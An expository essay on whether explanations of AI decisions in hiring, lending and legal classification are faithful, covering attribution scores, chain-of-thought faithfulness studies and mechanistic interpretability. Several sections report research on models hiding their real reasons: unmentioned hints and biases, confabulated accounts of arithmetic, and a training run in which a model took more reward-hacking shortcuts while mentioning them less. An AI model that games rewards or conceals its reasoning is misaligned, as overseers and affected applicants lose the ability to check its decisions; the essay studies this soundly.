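A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower the model's score substantially, and a sufficiency close to zero, because those words alone should nearly reproduce the output. In the two-word review, highlighting "not" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.7 and a sufficiency of 0.4. Highlighting "bad" gives 0.4 and 0.7, which is worse on both. The Shapley display highlights only "not", so it does better on these tests even though its zero for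 "bad" is misleading. The tests only check which words rank highest, so they can't detect whether a reader would misinterpret the numbers.

A more common objection is that deleting words damages the text. "Bad" could be a real review, but a CV with twenty words missing is unlike anything in the training data. If the score drops, the words may have been important, or the model may behave erratically on broken text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this objection into its definition of faithful attribution scores. The scores must predict the effect of changing the input, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in training. Gradient methods fail the first requirement because they measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, while people want to know about whole words. Deletion methods fail the second unless the developer trained the model on texts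 with missing words, which an outside auditor can't arrange.

Deletion can also miss words that mattered. If a CV mentions the same gap twice, removing just one mention may not change the decision. Models that write text can also replace deleted information with what they learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) used biographies to test methods that trace a generated sentence back to sentences in its source. Removing the selected source sentences had a limited effect with every method, because the models could still produce plausible text from memory. On one measure, methods based on word overlap, including plain string matching, did better than others. String matching compares two texts without examining the model, so a good result on that measure is weak evidence of faithfulness.

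### Explanations of a court-case classifier

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) shows what can happen when an auditor relies on these tests. The researchers used 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They fine-tuned LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention were at issue in each case. They trained a second version with an added penalty meant to weaken stereotypes about how warm or competent people are. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and computed SHAP values for 200 test cases. To measure sufficiency, they kept only the highest-scoring tokens and replaced the rest with a mask token.

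| Average over five training runs | Original | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, keeping the top 1% of tokens (lower is better) | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| Sufficiency, keeping the top 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| Sufficiency, keeping the top 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |
| Difference in prediction rates by ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Difference in prediction rates by gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.670 | 0.656 |

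The explanations became less faithful by this measure in all five runs, while fairness hardly changed and neither did accuracy. A control penalty that paired the same words at random had the same effect, so the stereotypes were not the cause. El Kacemi and colleagues concluded that assessing the quality of explanations can't replace measuring fairness directly. An auditor who looked only at the explanations would have seen a clear change but learned nothing from it about how the model treats different groups.

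The fairness figures are rough because the groups were based on keywords. Of the 1,000 test cases, 931 were counted as one gender group because they contained a gendered term. The faithfulness figures may also be unreliable. SHAP used only 128 altered copies of each document, and most documents filled the model's 512-token limit, so there were far more unknown values than observations. However, integrated gradients, which don't depend on that sampling, gave results in the same direction.

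The original model's figures are odd too. Keeping about 51 tokens brought the prediction hardly any closer to the original than keeping about 5. The masks probably dominate the result, although five tokens might carry nearly all the useful evidence. BERT's developers hid about 15% of the tokens in its training texts, whereas this test hides 90% to 99%. El Kacemi and colleagues warn that the model's probabilities may be unreliable on such input.

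### When methods disagree, and when they agree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median rank correlations were below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable. The 2026 paper argues that such disagreement is to be expected because many of the methods compute different quantities, and that it is informative only when the methods share the same baseline and the same way of changing the input.

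This is a fair defence of the mathematics, and the table for "not bad" supports it, since every row is correct. But it is less useful to someone who has to act on the result. Suppose an employer's expert uses Shapley values and reports that a phrase in a CV had no influence, while the applicant's expert deletes the phrase and reports a large effect. Neither expert has made an error, and a judge would have to know what each number means to decide which one is relevant to the case. The party that produces an explanation can also influence what it shows by choosing the method and settings or by how it trains the model.

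Agreement between methods does not prove that they are faithful either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared SHAP with gradient-based and other scores for features inside a language model (patterns of activity rather than words). The methods agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). But their scores poorly matched how much the output changed when Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off or turned them up.

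A much lower bar is that an explanation should at least depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. A randomized network no longer contains what the model learned, so its explanations should change. Plain gradients did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant, kept producing much the same picture, apparently because it mostly traces the edges in the image. Although the experiment used images, highlights in text can also fall on sensible-looking words without reflecting anything the model has learned. An explanation that passes this test can still be misleading.

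### What the theorems rule out

Better methods might solve some of these problems, but any method that gives each word a score is limited in what it can guarantee. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their users usually consider this a strength.

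Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model reacts to some input when it changes slightly, and has only the attribution score to go on. The auditor's rule has a sensitivity (how often it detects a reaction that exists) and a specificity (how often it correctly reports that there is none). Guessing by coin toss gives 0.5 for each, a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any complete and linear method, and any rule based on its scores,

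sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

in the worst case over all models of a reasonably flexible kind, which includes ordinary neural networks. The proof builds two models that behave differently near the applicant's text but get the same score. This is possible because a complete score also reflects the model's behaviour near the baseline, which may be far away. A builder can keep the local behaviour fixed and adjust the distant behaviour until the score takes any desired value. The zero for "bad" has the same source, since half of it comes from the model's reaction to an empty review that nobody wrote.

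A score of zero therefore does not show that an input has no effect, and a positive score does not show that more of it would help. Researchers do make these inferences. In a 2021 *Nature* article, for example, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the survival measure.

The theorem covers the worst case, and these methods might work better on trained models than on the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five made up of tables (including credit applications) and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was near chance on images. The experiments didn't include text. The proof assumes inputs that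 vary continuously, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to inputs with more than a few possible values. Each position in a text has many possible values, since it can hold any token in the vocabulary.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit. When inputs are correlated, as words in ordinary writing almost always are, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. Roughly, if "warehouse" and "logistics" nearly always occur together, one good model may depend mainly on "warehouse" and an equally good one on "logistics". A ranking that stays the same for both models must misdescribe one of them.

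Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too suddenly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the reactions they define as significant, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is practical for testing whether the phrase about her father matters, but not for giving a complete account of a letter.

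### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models that are very small by 2026 standards. Attribution does work on larger ones, at least by the usual tests. Models that write out their reasoning before answering pose a particular problem, because a word in the prompt may affect the answer only through the sentences in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method called CAGE, which traces influence through those sentences instead of linking the answer directly to the prompt. On two sets of questions, with 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, CAGE beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%.

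The tests behind these improvements alter the input and measure the change in output, so the objection about unnatural text still applies. They also show only that one method is better than another, not that either is good enough to settle a dispute about a single case. Computing gradients also requires access to the model's weights, which a company renting a commercial model over the internet doesn't have. It has to use methods like LIME and SHAP, which need only inputs and outputs.

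### What developers get out of highlights

Attribution has a strong record in one role, helping developers find crude shortcuts. In the classic example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages from old internet discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94% of messages it hadn't seen. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are parts of message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had largely learned to recognise formatting, which was not apparent from its accuracy. With the headers removed, it relied on the names of frequent posters, which would be just as useless on messages from elsewhere.

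None of the theorems contradicts this. A developer can look at hundreds of explanations and needs only a few of them to highlight something absurd. Those highlights don't have to be right, because the developer can test them by deleting the headers and retraining the model. A rejected applicant has one text and usually no way to run such a test, so it is much less clear whether LIME would help her contest the decision.

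Highlights are also better at revealing bias than at ruling it out. According to El Kacemi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations based on input words could flag biased predictions by hate-speech detectors, but were unreliable for choosing which of several models was fairest. An employer has good reason to investigate if "women's" is highlighted in a CV, but the word may still have counted against the applicant if it isn't, just as "bad" would have gone unmarked in a review even though the decision depended on it.

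## Are a language model's stated reasons its real reasons?

A language model can also generate an explanation of its decision in ordinary sentences, which a scorecard can't do. Most people would find a paragraph about the logistics manager's limited leadership experience easier to follow than a CV with coloured words, but the paragraph could sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its decision.

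### Reasons written before and after the answer

Because a GPT-type model writes one token at a time, reasons it gives after the score can't have influenced the score. The model generates them from the CV, the prompt and the "2.1", sometimes as a single line, like the rationales ChatGPT wrote for grant descriptions. It can still draw on the vectors that led to the score, but nothing guarantees that it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, mention a simple case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying digits, but researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had used a different method.

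Reasons written before the answer are called a chain of thought. They can affect the score because the model processes them when it computes the answer. But it also processes the CV again, so the gap in the logistics manager's CV can affect the score either directly or through the written reasoning. A direct effect need not appear in the reasoning at all, and an indirect one might appear only as harsher comments about something else, such as her leadership.

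Many researchers call both kinds self-explanations, although *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for reasons written after the prediction. Barez and colleagues think the design of transformers makes it hard for either kind to give the model's real reasons. A transformer runs many computations in parallel, but a written argument goes one step at a time, so the text can describe at most one of several processes that contributed to the answer. Much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

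### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues set out four conditions, and one of their examples can illustrate them all. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes out Pythagoras' theorem, gets 13 cm for the third side, and adds the sides to get 30 cm.

- **Causal relevance:** each step has to matter to the answer. If a researcher changes "the third side is 13" to "the third side is not 13" and the model still answers 30, the step was irrelevant.
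- **Causal dependence:** the answer has to come from the reasoning and not from something else. Suppose the question includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model answers 32 without mentioning that line.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning has to include every critical cause. A model that recognised this triangle from its training data, but wrote out only the calculation, would fail.
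- **Soundness:** the steps have to be valid. A model fails if it calculates the third side as 16, then adds 13 anyway and reaches the correct total.

Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The second claim seems right. If a model marks the applicant down because of a foolish inference and writes that inference in its reasoning, the explanation is faithful, and her lawyer could use it to contest the decision. Completeness probably matters most to her, but it is also the vaguest condition, since someone has to judge which causes are critical.

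A good deal of research depends on these conditions being met. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought, and had GPT-4o classify them from extracts. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument would fail if the written reasoning were unfaithful. Another 15.2% presented the reasoning to readers as an explanation but did not otherwise rely on it. Reliance was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, but that sample is too small to say much about those fields.

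### Planting a reason and looking for it

Researchers don't know a model's real reasons in advance, so they often introduce one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and ask again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

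Barez and colleagues recount the best-known early experiment, which Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The hint was that the correct option had the same letter in every worked example in the prompt. The models often chose that letter for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. They never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and instead argued in detail for whichever wrong answer it had led them to.

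It might be unfair to expect a model to report a pattern that subtle. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested a much more obvious hint, an explicit answer placed in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both are reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought. This training seems to help, since Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. The two results for DeepSeek-R1 differ by 20 points, so no single percentage can describe how often a model discloses its reasons.

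The results also depend on which text the researchers read. Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that about 87.5% of the working texts contained words acknowledging a hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. The count relied on keywords, so some of those texts may have mentioned the hint without presenting it as a reason. Even so, an applicant who receives only the final answer could miss information that is in the employer's logs.

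Hint experiments are becoming less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted hints sway newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

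### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint experiments test only whether a model reports one particular influence, which is narrower than faithfulness. Any summary of a large computation leaves things out, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models. Their hints included a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, the answer placed in the question's formatting code, and black squares marking the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. The researchers then ran other tests on the same chains. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots, which changed the answer in more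 than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In those cases, the reasoning had affected the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

They also asked each question many times. The chance of getting at least one chain of thought that mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% in 16 attempts for one model, but stayed below 50% for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that the reasoning was often merely incomplete. This measure is generous, because a model with a 13% chance of mentioning the professor in each attempt would also reach about 90% in 16 attempts, and an applicant usually gets only one explanation.

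Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar increases for every kind of hint, whereas the small models' results for the formatting code and the black squares hardly improved. But the results would look the same if the models almost never mentioned those hints. Also, only 36% of the mentions that the automated judge reported were real. However, the results of the other tests held up when Zaman and Srivastava kept only the chains with no hint-related words.

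Their strongest evidence comes from separating the two routes to an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer to question x after chain of thought c. Adding the hint changes the question to xₕ and the chain to cₕ. Averaged over many questions,

Direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they leave out the hint but use the reasoning the model wrote with it. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 10% at first, 30% with only the hint added, and 35% with only the reasoning changed. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points, and the indirect effect is 25.

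With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though none of these chains of thought mentioned the professor. The written reasoning therefore helped determine the answer, rather than only justifying it afterwards. This is a problem for someone contesting a decision, because a hint can slant the reasoning, and so change the answer, without appearing anywhere in the text.

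### Unmentioned bias in hiring and lending

Planted hints are artificial, since a real CV would not include a note saying which score a Stanford professor prefers. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that could occur in real applications. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, and had the models reason in writing before each one.

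Another language model read 30 of the applications for each task and proposed factors that might matter. It then wrote two versions of many applications, one with a given factor and one without it. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a factor as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

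In the hiring task, the models read 1,336 CVs and decided whether to interview each candidate. Five of the seven models favoured women without citing sex as a reason, and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations without citing race. The differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points. At 3 points, putting a woman's name instead of a man's on every CV would lead to about 40 more interviews. Karvonen and Marks had earlier found larger effects of 6% to 12% on the same CVs. They also found that bias falls when models write out their reasoning first, which may explain why the effects here were smaller.

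Two loan applications, identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion, show how the bias can stay hidden. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because of its ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Anyone who read only the rejection would see an ordinary financial argument. The debt ratio may have decided the outcome both times, as in the hint experiments, with religion affecting how the model wrote about it. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

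Some of the factors were not protected traits. Two Gemma models approved loan applications written in a formal tone more often than informal ones, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the effects might partly reflect quirks in the rewritten applications. Their method also finds only the factors that the proposing model proposed. To test the method, they put secret biases in one model's instructions, and the method detected 85% of them.

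Grok 4.1 Fast was the exception. One race-related factor appeared in the reasoning of 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a mention is not necessarily an admission that the factor mattered. In loan decisions, Grok's reasoning often included a statement that the person's background was irrelevant, and the researchers' check counted this as a mention. The check therefore can't show whether such statements were true.

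Arcuschin and colleagues tested models from 2025, several of which now have successors. Their results also describe effects across groups of applicants. If a name shifts interview decisions by 4 points, it changes the decision for only a few candidates, and the model's chain of thought for a rejected applicant doesn't show whether she was one of them.

### Using explanations to predict decisions

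Mayne and colleagues took a more positive approach, arguing that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave on similar inputs. For example, if a model's stated reason for predicting heart disease is the patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The cases covered subjects such as heart disease, income, moral dilemmas and whether an employee was about to resign. For each pair, the model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

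Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, which is a gain of 0.3. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the observers' predictions less accurate on average.

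Every model's explanations improved the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or normalised gains of 11% to 37%. The result held when the observers read the chain of thought instead of the explanation meant for users. Gains varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

An explanation from a different model might help just as much, simply by suggesting sensible criteria. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, for example replacing GPT-5's explanation with one from Claude 4.5.

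| Models being predicted | Gain from their own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than those from other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some access to their own decision process. But the advantage was small, since a model with no access to the one it was explaining could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit by guessing plausible reasons, perhaps because both models had learned similar criteria from similar text.

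Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

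This test and the bias experiments can give opposite impressions of the same model. If religion changes 4% of a model's decisions, an observer unaware of this loses at most about 4 points of accuracy in predicting them. An explanation could therefore be very useful for prediction and still omit the one factor that made a decision unlawful. However, Mayne and colleagues found no sign in the income task that explanations were more often misleading when sex, race or age changed. They were misleading more often when education or occupation changed, which suggests that the models had difficulty describing complicated criteria rather than a tendency to hide social bias.

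The main results also come from tables that the researchers turned into short descriptions, with paired cases that differed in at most two fields. A letter or a CV has no such fields to vary. Mayne and colleagues did apply the method to one set of questions that didn't start as a table, but they say the method measures average behaviour, which may not be enough where every case matters.

These tests measure different things. Hint experiments check whether a model reports a known influence, and replacing the reasoning with dots checks whether the written text affects the answer. The prediction test measures how much an observer learns about similar cases. Dhaini and colleagues found that faithfulness measures can disagree substantially about the same explanations, so a vendor that calls its model's reasoning "faithful" should have to name the test it used.

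### Training a model to leave things out

People also give reasons that are not their real ones, and some researchers ask whether faithfulness is too strict a standard for machines. Barez and colleagues argue that it is not, because in important matters other people can check a person's account against documents, while a chain of thought often isn't checked this way. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its reasons out of the text.

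*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but solutions that looked like hacks became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

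If the 26% increase was in the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Dragan and Popa present this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

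A company that sells hiring software might be tempted to penalize its model for mentioning an applicant's age or time spent on care work in its reasoning, because such mentions would be damaging in court. The penalty would remove many of them, but Google's experience suggests that the model could go on using the information. The applicant's lawyer would then have less evidence that it did.

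## How much can be learned by looking inside the network?

A company can train its hiring model never to mention care work, but the model still computes each score from its internal vectors, and anyone who has the weights can record those vectors. Activations are the values in these vectors for a particular text. A full recording of the logistics manager's case would contain every number that led to her score of 2.1, but it would be unreadable because nobody has a list of what the numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out.

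### Probes

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one chosen concept in a model's activations. To build one for family care, they might run a few hundred CVs through the model, some that mention care and some that don't, and save one vector h from each. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

P(care) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. This is the lender's scorecard again, except that its fields are the numbers in the vector, which have no names.

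Researchers test a probe on texts it wasn't trained on. If it gets those right, the activations contain information about care. The model may still not use that information, just as a model that can infer race from a name doesn't necessarily decide by race. A probe also finds only what somebody chose to look for. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) points out that a fixed set of concepts can miss patterns the model has learned for itself.

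### Features that nobody chose

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without a list to start from. Single units are a poor place to look. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain that one unit often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has units. The autoencoder instead describes each activation as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

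ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Researchers call each direction d a feature, and a is how active that feature is on the text (zero or more). Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reproduce. The second is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero so that a person has only a few to read. The number λ sets how strong the penalty is.

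Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the dictionary has a feature for career breaks in the direction (1, 0) and another for family matters in the direction (0, 1). Activities of 3 and 4 reproduce the activation exactly, with a loss of 7 if λ is 1. A single feature for "left work to care for family", in the direction (0.6, 0.8), reproduces it with an activity of 5 and a loss of 5. Training therefore favours the more specific feature if the dictionary has room for it.

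This happens in practice. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature in a similar dictionary was active on all twelve. An auditor who found a "career break" feature inactive on the logistics manager's CV could not conclude that the gap had no effect, because a narrower feature might have been active instead.

The features in the dictionary also come without labels. Usually a second language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a description as its label. Another model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active, and the label is scored by how well the predictions match the feature's actual activity. Feldhus and Kopf report that when researchers first did this on a large scale, for the units of GPT-2 XL, only 1,000 of 307,200 labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Single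 units are harder to label than features, so this result probably understates what is possible now.

People mislabel features too. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it was specific to adding 6 and 9. They caught the mistake by testing all 10,000 two-digit addition problems. Nobody can check a "leadership experience" feature this way, because the texts it might respond to can't all be listed.

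Feldhus and Kopf also cite results from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on some tests. An investigator who already suspects that the career gap mattered should probably start with a probe. The case for using a sparse autoencoder is stronger when nobody knows what to look for.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether a concept affects the output, researchers change the activation and let the remaining layers run as usual:

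h′ = h + αv

Here v is the concept's direction, taken from a probe or a dictionary. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and features they had labelled "Texas" were active although the prompt didn't mention the state. When they suppressed these features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably have failed if the "Texas" label were wrong, so it tests the label much better than asking whether it sounds right.

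Interventions, like deleting words, can push the model into states that no real text would produce. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had to set features to six times their normal activity to get the predicted change. They take the high strengths needed in some cases as a sign that their features captured only part of the mechanism.

Most of this research concerns general chatbots, but WebWire's *Facilitating Audits of Language Models* (2026), a press release about a tool from the Montreal institute Mila, describes tests on classifiers, which are closer to a CV screener. The tool sorts activations into a dictionary of concepts, each shown as a group of words. Erasing one concept lowered accuracy by up to 93%. In a glowing film review, the concept consisted of words such as "superb" and "outstanding", and without it the model no longer classified the review as positive. Another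 review praised an actor's impersonations, but the model classified it as negative, apparently because of a concept made up of words like "parody" and "fake".

A rejected applicant would want this kind of finding. However, the release reports an erasure test for the glowing review but none for the misjudged one, so the explanation of the mistake is less well supported. It also reports that four AI judges found the tool's explanations the most convincing about two-thirds of the time, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

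### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

An attribution graph goes further than a list of features, because it shows which features influenced which others on the way to one output token. Ameisen and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the step in each layer that processes every token's row separately. Its features replace the original units.
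2. For one prompt, they copy the original model's attention weights and add a correction wherever the imitation is wrong. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. They calculate the influence of each feature s on each later feature t as its activity times a connecting weight, aₛ × wₛₜ. The influences on a feature add up to its total input.
4. They remove the weaker connections, label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

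The third step produces something like a scorecard, listing the exact contribution of each feature, but it holds for only one prompt, and somebody had to interpret the features.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contains two main parallel routes. One approximates the sum, using features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95.

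When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the carrying method that Barez and colleagues cite, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 is carried. The researchers also drew a graph for this conversation and found the same features as before. The model did combine 6 and 9, as it said, but the graph shows an estimate near 92 instead of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add in a different way.

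The researchers checked the two routes by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the general picture of two routes but don't confirm every detail.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one citation, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, because the journal's numbering starts from a year ending in 9. An auditor who searched a hiring model for a feature called "age" could easily overlook a feature like this, even if the model used it to work out an applicant's age from a graduation year.

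### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their published examples are the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The imitation also got worse as the model got larger:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
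|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Without the corrections from the second step, the substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. The test excluded easy tokens, where the original was more than 80% confident. The corrections guarantee the right output but don't explain how the model reached it. In the graph for a malware request with scrambled capitals and spelling, corrections accounted for almost everything in the part covering the scrambled words. A CV full of odd formatting might cause a similar problem.

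Copying the attention weights leaves a second gap in the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks text after the letter B, but it didn't show how the model picked 1945, because that happened through attention. A graph of a model choosing between "shortlist" and "reject" may well have the same gap. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds attention to the graphs and calls this a significant improvement, though it leaves many questions about attention unanswered.

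The size of these graphs is also a problem, since even a short prompt can produce one with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the features and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but the remaining graph can still have tens of thousands of connections.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs as a whole against the original model. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the model. That is accurate enough to suggest what to test next, but hardly enough to settle what happened in one case. The predictions became much less accurate many layers after the change.

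### Putting activations into words

Reading a graph takes a specialist a long time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose output anyone can read. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, called the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training minimises the squared difference between the original activation and its reconstruction, ‖h − ĥ‖².

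The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

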